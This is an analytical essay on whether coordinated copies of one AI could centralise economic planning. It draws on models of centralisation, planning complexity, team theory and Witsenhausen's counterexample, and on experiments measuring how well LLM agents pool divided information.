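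A central AI, "mega-Sundar", sits above them. It keeps sending out specialised copies and reabsorbing what they have learned, through summaries, direct changes to its weights, or latent representations, the strings of numbers that a network uses internally in place of words. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar alone, since one good decision at the top could be worth billions. Mega-Sundar could use that computing to work out, for instance, how the American competition authorities would react if Google bought eBay, and then to compare a thousand alternatives.

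Patel labels the essay as speculation and gives a 25% chance that it roughly describes how such firms will work. Its weakest point is the claim about miscommunication. He argues that internal numbers would pass without loss to "an exact copy of you", but he expects the copies to be highly specialised, so they would not be exact. The more they gain from specialising, the less sure they can be that the same numbers mean the same thing to each of them. In a footnote, he suggests that it may be better for AIs to go on communicating in separate tokens, because compressing a thought forces the sender to work out what matters. If so, the AIs would deliberately leave things out, and would sometimes leave out the wrong things.

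Patel does not expect a single firm to absorb the whole economy. He argues, following the essayist Gwern Branwen, that a planner inside a firm needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses supply. A firm that grew too large could keep improving its plans by its own standards while customers wanted something else. Mega-Sundar's simulations of the eBay purchase would have the same weakness, because they could only be as accurate as what it had learned about regulators.

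### When control by the centre pays

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the case for centralisation mathematically. Their model has a headquarters and N local managers, and it compares the headquarters owning all the shops with each manager owning her own. Which arrangement is better depends on three quantities.

- λ, the coordination multiplier, is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs her shop together with others. If λ is 1, there is nothing to gain from coordination.
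- α, local autonomy, is the share of the value of her effort that a manager could still realise with her shop if she had to do without headquarters.
- K is the number of shops whose information headquarters can process.

Ownership by the centre yields more in total if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten shops and α = 0.2, the threshold is about 2.5 if headquarters can process five shops, and 1.24 if it can process all ten. AI lowers the threshold by raising K. The formula is a sufficient condition, so central ownership can also win below the threshold, for example when headquarters' own effort matters a great deal. The model also assumes that coordination multiplies a manager's productivity by the same λ regardless of which shops headquarters combines, or how many. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this assumption quite strong.

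The formula comes from bargaining. Nobody can write a contract for effort in advance, so the parties divide the profit afterwards, and each gets its Shapley value. This is the average of what a party adds when it arrives, taken over every order in which the parties could arrive one by one. In a made-up example with two managers and a headquarters, one manager spends an extra hour learning what her neighbourhood likes. This adds 12 to the profit of the whole chain, 6 to what she and headquarters could earn from her shop alone, and 1.2 to what she could earn from the shop by herself (so α is 0.2). If she owns the shop, her share of the gain is 12/3 + 6/6 + 1.2/2, or 5.6. If headquarters owns both shops and λ is 1.8, her share is 12/3 + (1.8 × 6)/6, or 5.8. Central ownership then gives her slightly more reason to make the effort, but it would give her less if λ were below 1.6.

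In both cases she gets less than half of the 12 that her hour is worth to the chain, so she will stop too soon. A copy that shared the chain's goal would count the whole 12, whoever owned the shop. In the model, the parties always end up cooperating, and what they can produce together is the same under both kinds of ownership. So once everyone wants the same thing, both kinds of ownership do equally well, and the inequality doesn't favour either.

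How many units a centre can process and how much coordination adds are still useful questions. Suppose that ten branches each produce 1 when they decide for themselves, and that the centre can raise the output of any branch it directs to λ. If the centre can handle five branches and the others stand idle, central control raises total output only if λ is above 2. But a bloc would leave the other five to decide for themselves, so the total would be 5λ + 5, which exceeds 10 when λ exceeds 1. On this simple reckoning, the centre should direct as many branches as it can handle whenever coordination yields a gain after subtracting the resources used for recording, sending and computing. The model leaves out these resources. It treats knowledge as either impossible to transfer or transferable without effort, and K as a fixed number.

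In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Avi Goldfarb questions whether knowledge will move in the direction Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect. He points out that in a café franchise, much of the knowledge that is hard to write down is at headquarters, in its skill at marketing and managing suppliers, while many local decisions already follow a manual. If AI makes hard-to-write-down knowledge transferable, it could give the branches the head office's skills, and a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large chain does. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly and to let one person do what used to take a department. He notes that online platforms such as Shopify already supply small sellers with tools for logistics and payments while leaving the decisions to the sellers.

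Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that the same logic can favour moving decisions out to the branches, but maintain that the centre keeps its advantage when the branches' decisions depend heavily on one another. In a bloc of copies, Goldfarb's point holds from the start, because every branch already has the skills of the copy at headquarters. The kitchen would be unlikely to have better judgement than the branches. Its advantage would be having information from all forty branches at once, and it would lose some of that advantage if the branches could read each other's reports.

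The retail figures that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite do not settle this disagreement. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40% now. The rise is consistent with their argument that information technology favours large firms, but it shows little about how much Walmart's stores decide for themselves, and most of it came before modern AI.

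### What it costs to compute a plan

Suppose the reports have arrived and are accurate. A standard way to turn them into a plan is linear programming, which finds the plan that scores highest on some goal with the resources available. The kitchen has 100 kilos of flour and 80 hours of oven time. A tray of rolls takes 2 kilos and 1 hour and earns 5. A tray of cakes takes 1 kilo and 2 hours and earns 4. The best plan is 40 trays of rolls and 20 of cakes, which uses all the flour and oven time and earns 280. Solving the programme also gives the shadow prices, which are the extra profit from one more unit of each resource. Here they are 2 for a kilo of flour and 1 for an hour of oven time.

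The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed this method, and some of his colleagues hoped to run the whole economy with it. Shalizi estimated how much computation that would take. With the best general methods he knew of, the number of arithmetic steps grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities to decide, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as much work. Good commercial software in 2012 could solve a problem with 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. A problem of that size could include Nove's 12 million products, but the plan also has to say where each product goes, and with a thousand places there are 12 billion variables. A single plan would then take about a thousand years to compute.

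Shalizi also rules out some shortcuts. Accepting a rougher answer saves hardly any time. As far as anyone knows, computing only the right prices and leaving firms to do the rest is as hard as computing the whole plan. The planner could split the economy into parts and solve each separately, but the parts all draw on the same labour and materials, so each solution would be wrong about how much the others were using. He remarks that each of the separate computers would then look very much like a firm, and their mistakes about one another would look like "the anarchy of the market".

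Paul Cockshott, a Scottish computer scientist and socialist, takes the opposite view. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* he presented a method for balancing a plan whose computing time grows only like N log N, or slightly faster than the size of the economy. In a reply to critics, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi objected that the paper solves an easier problem. Once someone has decided how much of each product to make and chosen one way of making it, Cockshott's method quickly adds up the steel, coal and labour required. It does not choose between different plans or different ways of making steel, as Kantorovich's method was meant to do.

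Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, report that a planning model can pick out the efficient production methods from many feasible ones. They also describe a newer algorithm of Cockshott's from 2019, whose running time he suggests also grows like n log n. He projected that a supercomputer could use it to plan five years of an economy with 200 million products in 22 minutes. If each product counts as one variable in each year, that is a billion variables. At the same rate of growth, Shalizi's 12 billion variables would take about five hours.

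The two estimates for roughly the same problem are a thousand years and an afternoon. Part of the difference comes from using a desktop computer or a supercomputer, but most of it comes from different estimates of how fast the computation grows with the size of the problem. Extrapolating from small tests can't settle that, and Cockshott had run his method only on test economies with few variables. Dapprich and Cockshott both found that the older, more established simplex algorithm took time that grew roughly like n³, which is much closer to Shalizi's figure. Dapprich and Greenwood add that existing models plan whole sectors, not individual firms in particular places, and that adding this detail would make the calculation much harder.

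Better software could shorten the computation. By the mathematician Martin Grötschel's estimate, a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, because of faster machines and better algorithms. Another gain of that size would cut Shalizi's thousand years to about twelve minutes, but it is not guaranteed. According to Shalizi, running many processors at once easily speeds up the work only when the problem splits into weakly connected parts, and finding those parts is also a hard problem. Still, he described the difficulties as ones of "scale, not principle". He has no doubt that a company can plan this way within limits, and he expects the limits to widen as computers improve.

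Fixed costs are harder to deal with. Heating an oven costs the same for one tray as for ten, and a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew even if the plane is empty. Linear programming requires that any mixture of two possible plans is also possible, which fails with fixed costs because nobody can run half a flight. No efficient general method is known for solving such problems. Markets don't solve them perfectly either. Shalizi notes that industries with large fixed costs tend towards monopoly.

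The programme also needs a goal to maximise. Profit works for the bakeries, but not for a bloc that has taken over the entire economy, which is what Dai had in mind when he suggested that copies of one AGI might control everything. Shalizi points out that profit is a claim on goods that other people make, and an economy as a whole cannot get richer by accumulating claims on itself. Someone would have to decide how many towels to give up for another thousand nappies, and do the same for every pair of goods. Cockshott and his co-author Allin Cottrell proposed getting these values from consumers. The planners first adjust the price of each consumer good until people buy the amount available. They then plan to make more of the good if that price is higher than the cost of making it, and less if it is lower. This gives the bloc the values it was missing, but it requires a market for consumer goods.

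### Delay

Even a simple calculation takes time when it draws on many reports. Roy Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled the managers of a firm as processors of limited capacity, and judged an organisation by how many of them it needs and how long it takes to turn information into a decision. Say that a bloc wants to know how much flour a million agents have between them, and that an agent can add two numbers in one step. One agent alone would need almost a million steps. A tree of agents is much faster:

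1. In the first step half a million agents add the reports in pairs.
2. In the next, a quarter of a million add those results in pairs.
3. The number of figures halves each time, and after 20 steps there is only one left.

If a second million agents joined, the tree would need one extra step. For the original million, the bloc could not finish in fewer than about 20 steps, however many agents it assigned to the job, because no agent can add more than two numbers at a time.

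Adding is the easy case, because the centre loses nothing if it wants only the total. Suppose instead that each agent reads two one-page reports and writes a one-page summary. After 20 rounds, an average report accounts for about a millionth of the final page. The 7.40 train will have dropped out of the summaries unless an agent near the bottom of the tree realised that it mattered. Agents that can read a thousand pages at once would need only two rounds, but they would still have to discard 999 of every thousand pages in the first.

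In Radner's basic set-up, all the data arrive at once and the organisation has one problem to solve. In real organisations, new facts arrive while managers are still working on the old ones. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) examines how this affects the advantages of size. A larger organisation can spread different risks and share information and costs, but it has more to process, so a larger share of the information the centre acts on is out of date. Van Zandt's *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* finds that delay and administrative costs together limit how large a hierarchy can usefully become. The limit is lower when conditions change faster, and higher when the lower offices can make some decisions themselves. These models don't include conflicting aims, so a shared goal would not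 remove the limits, though faster processors would raise them.

Central coordination is also limited by the time a signal takes to travel. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message to the other side of the world and back takes at least a fifth of a second. That delay doesn't matter for an order of flour, but it matters in some of the cases Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention. In share trading and drone combat, a local decision-maker can win by milliseconds, and landers on Mars have to act on their own. (They give 4.3 to 21 minutes for the round trip to Mars, but those figures fit a one-way signal.) Faster agents would run into this limit more often, since an agent that can make a hundred decisions a second could make twenty while it waits for an answer from the far side of the world.

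### Whether smarter agents outrun a smarter planner

AI makes planners better, but it also changes what they have to plan. Smarter agents will invent more products, react faster to each other and find more exceptions to rules. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that machines may multiply the contingencies that someone has to consider, and they call this a "red queen" scenario, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. If the economy becomes harder to plan as fast as the planner improves, central planning will never catch up. They do not develop the argument, but some of it can be checked against the costs above.

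Suppose AI makes the economy so much more complicated that the planner has ten times as many quantities to decide, but also gives the planner ten times as much computing power. If the work of computing a plan grows like n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities, the new plan needs over 3,000 times as much work and takes more than 300 times as long. If Cockshott is right and the work grows like n log n, the plan takes only slightly longer than before. If the centre needs only totals, ten times as many reports add three or four steps to Radner's tree. So the argument is much weaker against a centre that wants a few aggregate figures than against one that wants to work out everything in detail.

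The assumption that complexity grows as fast as computing power is a guess. It is most plausible where agents try to outwit each other, as traders and advertisers do, because each improvement on one side gives the other more to think about. Members of a bloc have no reason to outwit one another. They can also keep their own affairs simple, for example by not adding a twelfth kind of roll if the extra sales wouldn't justify a more complicated kitchen plan. No one in a market can make that choice for everyone. But a bloc can't choose how complicated its rivals and customers are, so the argument still applies where the bloc has to trade with a fast-changing outside economy.

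Even inside the bloc, when the agents on the spot are as clever as the one at the centre, some of what they know is hard to check because they worked it out themselves. A copy that has spent a week on why the ovens at the seaside branch keep failing can report its conclusion in a sentence, but the centre might need most of another week to check it properly, and the centre has 39 other branches. It can check a few cases and accept the rest, which is reasonable when every member has the same goal and is about equally able. But in the cases it accepts, the copy at the branch is in effect making the decision.

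## Deciding locally with a shared goal

Besides accepting some of a branch's conclusions unchecked, a bloc could leave many decisions to the copy that faces them. That copy knows the local facts, but it doesn't know everything the other branches know or what they are about to do. How much does the bloc lose as a result?

Economists study this case in team theory. Its subject is the team problem, a decision problem in which several agents share one payoff but know different things. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner gave the theory its standard form in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). *Modeling Social Organizations as Communication Networks* (Wolpert, Grana and colleagues, 2017) divides the economics of the firm into team theory, in which managers and their subordinates share a goal but have limited information and trouble coordinating, and a second body of work in which their goals conflict.

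### What makes up a team problem

A team problem has four parts:

- the state of the world, meaning all the relevant facts that the agents don't control, with probabilities on which they agree;
- the information structure, which specifies what each agent would see or hear in each state;
- a decision rule for each agent, which specifies what it does for each thing it might know, such as "if the 7.40 train isn't running, order 250 rolls";
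- one payoff, which depends on the state and on everybody's actions.

*Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (Saldi, 2023) gives a formal version in which an agent's rule can depend only on its own observation and on what all the agents know in common. The team chooses the rules together before anyone observes anything, looking for the combination with the lowest expected cost. Each agent then follows its own rule.

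This lets us define the value of a message exactly, as the expected payoff from the best rules with the message minus the expected payoff from the best rules without it. The team should send the message if its value exceeds what the team loses by sending, reading and using it. Before that loss is subtracted, the value is never negative, because the team could always keep the rules that ignore the message. Separate owners, however, can be worse off with more information. For example, if everyone learned in advance whose bakery would burn down, nobody could buy fire insurance.

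### An illustration with two branches

Suppose, as a made-up illustration, that two branches each choose an opening time. Let a₁ and a₂ be the number of hours before the usual time at which they open, and θ₁ and θ₂ the number of hours that would suit their own customers best. The θs are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the best time is typically about an hour earlier or later than usual. One van supplies both branches, which makes it expensive for them to open at different times. The chain's loss is

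(a₁ − θ₁)² + (a₂ − θ₂)² + c(a₁ − a₂)²,

where c measures how much coordination matters. Take c = 1 first.

- **A centre knows both conditions.** The loss is smallest when a₁ = (2θ₁ + θ₂)/3 and a₂ = (θ₁ + 2θ₂)/3. If the station branch should open an hour early and the seaside branch at the usual time, the centre opens them 40 and 20 minutes early. The loss is then (θ₁ − θ₂)²/3. Since (θ₁ − θ₂)² is 2 on average, the expected loss is 2/3.
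- **Each branch knows only its own condition.** Its best guess is that the other will open at the usual time, so it goes halfway and sets a = θ/2. Each branch misses its own best time by θ/2, which costs 1/4 on average, and the gap between the branches costs another 1/2. The expected loss is 1.
- **The centre decides but knows nothing.** Both branches open at the usual time, and the expected loss is 2.

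For other values of c, the expected loss is 2c/(1 + 2c) with full knowledge, 2c/(1 + c) when the agents decide locally without communicating, and 2 when a centre that knows nothing decides.

A real centre knows something but not everything. Say that its reports capture a share r of the variance in local conditions. It loses 2c/(1 + 2c) on the part it knows about and 2 on the part it misses, for a total of r × 2c/(1 + 2c) + (1 − r) × 2. This is less than the loss from silent local decisions only if

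r > (1 + 2c)/(1 + c)².

At c = 1 the centre has to capture more than 0.75 of the variance. At c = 1/4 it needs 0.96. At c = 4 it needs only 0.36, because the branches must match each other closely and even a badly informed centre can at least make them match. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig said that the centre keeps its advantage when the branches' decisions depend heavily on one another, and the formula quantifies this for the example.

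If the best opening times on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.9, a day-old report captures 81% of the variance (0.9 squared), and a two-day-old report captures 66%. At c = 1, a centre working from two-day-old reports does worse than branches that never communicate with each other. At c = 4, the centre still does better than those branches even when its reports are four days old.

The branches can also coordinate without central orders by reporting their conditions to each other. Suppose that only the station branch reports. The seaside branch can then adjust to the station branch's condition. Because the station branch knows that the seaside branch will partly follow, it can respond more closely to its own customers, moving by two thirds of θ₁ instead of half. At c = 1, the expected loss falls from 1 to 5/6. Adding a report from the seaside branch lowers it to 2/3, the same as for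 a centre that knows everything. Each report therefore reduces the expected loss by 1/6, and isn't worth sending if communication adds more than that to the loss.

The same holds when reports are imperfect. If the kitchen passes its reports on to the branches instead of issuing orders, each branch can combine them with its complete knowledge of its own condition. The table gives the expected loss for each arrangement when reports capture half the variance.

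| Arrangement | c = 1/4 | c = 1 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone opens at the usual time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Centre decides from the reports | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.44 |
| Branches decide in silence | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Branches decide after hearing the reports | 0.37 | 0.83 | 1.24 |
| Centre knows everything | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Local decisions with shared reports beat both branches that share nothing and a half-informed centre in every column, and would do so for any r between 0 and 1. So when the branches are as capable as the centre, as copies are, the centre should usually spread information and leave the decisions to the branches. The example leaves out the effort of reading the reports, which is trivial for two branches but not for forty, let alone 30,000. It also assumes that every branch knows exactly how the others will use what they hear, which is probably easier for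 copies of one system than for agents of different makes.

### What differing goals would add

The branches in the illustration report their conditions truthfully because they have no reason to misreport them. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an adviser can convey when her aims differ from those of the person she advises.

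Suppose a branch could sell any number of rolls from 0 to 1,000, all equally likely, and only its manager knows how many. The kitchen wants to send exactly that number, but the manager wants 100 more. For each of them, the loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the number sent and the number they want. If the kitchen believed her figures, she would add 100 to each. The kitchen would expect this and subtract 100, so she would add 200, and soon her figures would mean nothing.

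She can still give a vaguer report. If she reports "fewer than 300", the kitchen sends 150 rolls, and if she reports "more than 300", it sends 650. When she expects to sell exactly 300, she wants 400, which is equally far from 150 and 650. Below that she prefers 150 and above it 650, so she has no reason to lie. With a bias of this size, any arrangement with more than two messages would give her a reason to lie. The two messages capture 63% of the variance, and a copy that shared the kitchen's goal would capture all of it by reporting the number. If the manager wanted at least 250 extra rolls, the kitchen could learn nothing from her.

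The 63% is below the three quarters that a centre needed in the opening-time example at c = 1. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that shaded reports alone can make central control worse than local decisions when it would otherwise be better. Small differences in goals do much less harm. With a bias of 10 rolls, the manager can use seven messages, which capture 96% of the variance. A bloc of different systems that understood their owner's wishes slightly differently would therefore lose little through shading.

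Ricardo Alonso, Wouter Dessein and Niko Matouschek modelled shading and coordination together in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008). Their model has nearly the same losses as the two branches, but each division manager cares more about his own division than about the other. As coordination becomes more important, the managers' reports to each other become more informative and their reports to headquarters become less so, because each exaggerates to pull the common decision towards his own conditions. They found that local control can beat central control however much coordination matters, as long as the managers' interests are close enough.

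This argument for local control doesn't apply in a bloc, because copies would be equally truthful with the centre and with each other. If reporting were free, both arrangements would reach the full-knowledge loss. The choice between them would then depend only on knowledge costs. These results come from models and don't measure how much shading costs real firms. Firms limit shading with audits, and managers who exaggerate every year lose credibility.

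### Good rules that fit badly together

Team theorists know that agents with a shared goal can still face a version of suboptimal Nash equilibria, which Dai listed among the problems a shared goal would remove. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, distinguish rules that are best for the whole team from rules that are "person-by-person" optimal, meaning that no single agent could improve the result by changing its own rule.

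The two coincide in the opening-time example. Radner proved that they do for a broad class of problems in which the loss is bowl-shaped and no agent's action affects what another agent sees. *Deep Teams* (Arabneydi and Aghdam, 2019) gives an example where they don't coincide, in which two agents each choose a number of zero or more and the shared cost is the larger number. Similarly, if two crews are preparing a shop, it can open only when the slower crew has finished. If both plan to take five days, neither can bring the opening forward by hurrying alone, even though both want the shop to open as soon as possible.

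Two copies that planned together would both hurry. But agents that learn separately by trial and error could settle on five days and stay there, since neither would see any benefit from its own experiments. A similar difficulty arises when several plans are equally good. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that treating a team as a single planner gives the right value for the best plan but doesn't determine which of several best plans each agent will follow. A shared goal doesn't determine this either, so the agents also need a convention or a message.

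### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed that even two agents with one goal and a very simple task can need surprisingly complicated rules. If effects add up, penalties grow with the square of the error, and random disturbances follow a bell curve, the best rule for a single controller that remembers everything it has seen is linear, meaning that the controller responds in proportion to what it observes. He found that a linear rule may not be best when two controllers act in turn and the second doesn't know what the first one saw.

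His problem can be put in terms of an oven whose thermostat is wrong, typically by about 5 degrees in either direction:

1. The night shift knows the exact error but finds it expensive to adjust the thermostat. Moving it by u degrees costs 0.04 × u².
2. The morning shift can adjust it for free, but has to read the remaining error from a worn dial, which is itself typically wrong by about a degree.
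3. The final cost is the square of whatever error is left, plus what the night shift spent. The night shift can't leave a note.

With straight-line rules, the lowest cost is 0.96. Two such rules reach it, one in which the night shift removes about 4% of the error and one in which it removes about 96%. Under Witsenhausen's rule, the night shift instead moves the error to exactly +5 or −5, whichever is closer. When the morning shift sees 6.2 on the dial, it concludes that the true figure must be +5 and subtracts 5. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, calculate that this rule has a cost of 0.404, and a rule they found by computer search has a cost of only 0.174.

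The night shift's adjustment changes the thermostat and also makes the result easy for the morning shift to read. Doing both at once can greatly reduce the total penalty. Grover, Park and Sahai (2010), in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, consider an initial error a hundred times larger and a penalty on adjustments 400 times smaller. Straight-line rules then give a total penalty of about 1, while moving the state to the nearest of a series of points about ten units apart gives 0.00089. They also prove that no rule could give less than 0.00032, so the series of points is within a factor of three of the best.

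Nobody has found a formula for the best rule, even though the problem has only two agents, who each act once. Lu and Li claim that straight lines are always best if the initial error is typically no more than half the dial's error, and that otherwise they are best exactly when the penalty for adjusting is large enough. In the remaining cases, they argue, no rule from a very broad class of well-behaved functions is exactly optimal. The result is new, and they used AI tools to expand their arguments into detailed derivations, so it needs independent checking.

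Longer chains are harder still, because an agent in the middle has to read the signal from the agent before it and create a new one for the agent after it. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) studies such chains with every agent except the last restricted to linear rules. With three agents, it finds three combinations of rules that no small change would improve. Which of the three is best switches abruptly at two sizes of the initial error. A bloc that improved its rules gradually could therefore get stuck with a combination that used to be the best.

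For most of a bloc's work, though, the counterexample is mainly an argument for leaving a note. If the morning shift knew the original error and the night shift's rule, it could remove the whole error and the cost would be zero. The difficulty returns when messages are slow or unreliable. Grover and colleagues describe earlier findings that straight-line rules are optimal if the controllers have a perfect, instant channel between them, but that the problem can remain hard if the channel is noisy. Notes between copies always leave something out, so they resemble the noisy channel more than the perfect one.

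### How hard it is to find the best rules

Witsenhausen's problem is awkward partly because its quantities vary continuously. Computer scientists have asked how hard it is to find the best local rules when everything is finite, with a limited list of states, observations and actions. The standard result comes from Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, which appeared in 2002. It concerns tasks with several steps, where chance and the agents' actions together determine what happens next. The difficulty depends on who sees what:

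| Who decides | Difficulty of finding the best rules |
|---|---|
| One controller who sees everything | Manageable: the work grows like a fixed power of the size of the problem |
| One controller who sees only part of the situation | PSPACE-complete: a modest amount of memory is enough, but the time needed probably grows exponentially |
| Two or more controllers who see different parts | NEXP-complete: provably no method whose work grows only like a fixed power |

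NEXP contains problems whose answers can be exponentially long, so just writing one down may take exponential time. A NEXP-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Researchers have proved that no fast method exists for these problems, whereas they only believe this about the better-known NP-complete problems. Solving a NEXP-complete problem probably takes more than exponential time in the worst case.

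Planning for two agents is much harder than planning for one because neither agent knows what the other has seen. Suppose that each agent makes ten decisions with two options each and sees one yes-or-no signal between decisions. Its rule has to cover 1,023 possible situations, so the number of possible pairs of rules has 616 digits. A single controller with an incomplete view also has a huge number of rules to choose from, but it can deal with each situation separately. Once it has seen a "yes", it no longer matters what it would have done after a "no". With two agents, the first doesn't know whether the second saw a "yes" or a "no", so its best action depends on what the second would do in both cases. That in turn depends on what the first would do in situations that haven't arisen.

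The proof by Bernstein and colleagues uses a puzzle with a huge square board and a set of tiles, with restrictions on which tiles may lie next to which. Each agent learns the position of one random square and has to name a tile for it, without knowing which square the other agent has. If the squares are the same, the tiles must match, and if they are neighbours, the tiles must be allowed side by side. The agents can be sure of succeeding only if they have agreed in advance on a legal pattern for the whole board. Thirty binary digits are enough to give the size of a board with a billion squares along each side, so a very short problem can require a very long plan. Copies of one system could easily agree on the same pattern, but they would first have to find one. If the agents could tell each other their squares, they would need only two tiles that fit.

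Garrido-Merchán notes that making every observation public reduces the difficulty to that of a problem with a single controller. But adding a communication channel doesn't always help. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that communication left the worst-case difficulty unchanged in every class of problem they studied. When messages carry a penalty, the agents also have to plan when to send them.

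These results concern finding the exact optimum in the worst case. A bakery chain can do well with rules that are good but not optimal, although guaranteeing a result close to the optimum is just as hard in the worst case. Goldman and Zilberstein also identified useful special cases that a computer can solve quickly, in which the agents work towards a definite end state. The results are not a reason to prefer separate owners to a bloc, because owners with different information face the same difficulty and also have reasons to mislead each other.

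Moving every decision to the centre doesn't make the calculation easy either. Arabneydi and Aghdam point out that 100 agents with two possible states each can be in about 10³⁰ combinations of states, too many for any planner to consider. They found a way around this when the agents are interchangeable. If 100 copies do the same job and each is either busy or free, only the number of busy copies matters, which leaves 101 possibilities. Each copy needs to know its own state and that number, and the work of finding the best rules then grows as a power of the number of agents. All the copies in a group must follow the same rule. The method allows several groups with different jobs, but each additional group multiplies the number of combinations, so the calculation gets harder again as the copies specialise.

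## How well AI agents with one goal pool what each of them knows

Team theory describes how well agents with one goal could do if they followed the best possible rules, but language-model agents follow whatever habits they picked up in training. Since 2025 several groups of researchers have given such agents a common task, divided the relevant facts among them and measured how well they did. In most of these experiments all the agents are copies of one model, so each team is a small bloc with one goal. Most of the models tested are at least a generation behind the best now available.

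### Facts that nobody mentions

Psychologists use puzzles called hidden profiles to test how well groups share information. A group has to choose between several options. The facts everybody knows favour a wrong option, but each member also knows something the others don't, and these private facts together reveal the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such puzzles for AI agents.

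In one scenario, four agents have to choose a place of refuge. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Only the first agent knows that the river is almost up to the bridge to West City, and only the second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a huge fire has stopped the truck. The right answer is North Hill, which people can still reach by road. Nobody tells the agents that they know different things.

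Li and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, all of which newer models have since overtaken. After discussion, groups of agents chose the right option 30.1% of the time, whereas a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best groups, copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, against 98.1% for one copy with all the facts. Stronger individual reasoning did not reliably improve a group's results, and groups of GPT-5 agents did little better than groups of much smaller models.

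People also have trouble pooling what they know. On three of the puzzles, discussion raised human groups' accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people given all the facts reached 60.4%. Copies of GPT-4.1 went from 0.8% to 23.3% after discussion, and reached 73.3% when given all the facts. The copies were therefore better than people at using the facts but worse at getting them from each other.

In every puzzle, the agents together already had the knowledge they needed. To find out where it got lost, Li and colleagues made each agent put everything it knew into its first message. On 18 of the puzzles, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could combine the facts once they had shared them. The 3.7% is oddly low, since groups of four GPT-4.1 agents scored 32.1% on a wider set of puzzles. The gain for GPT-4.1 may therefore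 be smaller than it looks, though it is large even from 32%.

Asking the agents to share information worked much less well than forcing them to. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% on three of the puzzles, 36.7% when warned that others might know different things, and 46.7% when told to share all information. Accuracy fell to 13.3% when Li and colleagues extended the discussion from 15 rounds to 20. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups faced only a handful of puzzles.

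These agents made a mistake similar to that of the bakery manager who didn't report the cancelled train because she didn't know anyone would care. There is no sign that the agents wanted different things. Team theory assumes that all the agents know who can see what, but the HiddenBench agents didn't. The transcripts show that the weaker groups also agreed too quickly, endorsing the obvious choice before anyone had mentioned a private fact. The better models remarked when a teammate's point was new to them and asked for more.

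Telling one agent to argue against the others, as a way to prevent quick agreement, helped one model and hurt another. It raised the accuracy of four GPT-4.1 agents from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 88.9% to 30.6%. A short routine worked better. Each agent shared one or two facts relevant to the decision and gave one reason the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds, the agents weighed the evidence and voted. On the 18 puzzles, this routine raised three models from below 20% to between 73% and 80%.

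### A chairman who knows nothing

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, replaced the fixed routine with a controller that runs the discussion without seeing any of the private facts. Each round has four steps:

1. Every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is.
2. The controller uses these reports and the transcript to estimate how uncertain and divided the group is, whether the last message added anything, and whether the agents are agreeing too soon.
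3. It chooses a move. It can challenge the leading answer, ask someone to explain a disagreement, ask for a fact that nobody has mentioned, or bring in an agent who has said little.
4. It picks a speaker. For a challenge or an explanation, this is the agent who disagrees most with the group, and otherwise the one who has spoken least.

The system also tests the possible moves in separate trial runs and switches if another move would have done much better. This takes a good deal of extra computing.

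Across 12 models, from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best controller averaged 83% on HiddenBench. Agents that simply took turns averaged about 26%, and agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them averaged 70%. These scores may not be fully comparable, because the controller's are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests that they come from 45 of the 65 puzzles, while the others fit the full set. If the controller had failed all 20 remaining puzzles, it would have averaged 57%, still more than twice the score for taking turns but below the score for having all the facts. The result is therefore good evidence that the controller helps, but weaker evidence that a well-run discussion beats giving every agent all the facts.

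The simplest controller, which followed fixed thresholds, performed best, doing slightly better than a language model in the same role. For example, it asked for a new fact whenever the last message repeated an old one. Bringing in agents who had said little mattered most. A bloc's coordinator can therefore be very useful without knowing more than the branches do.

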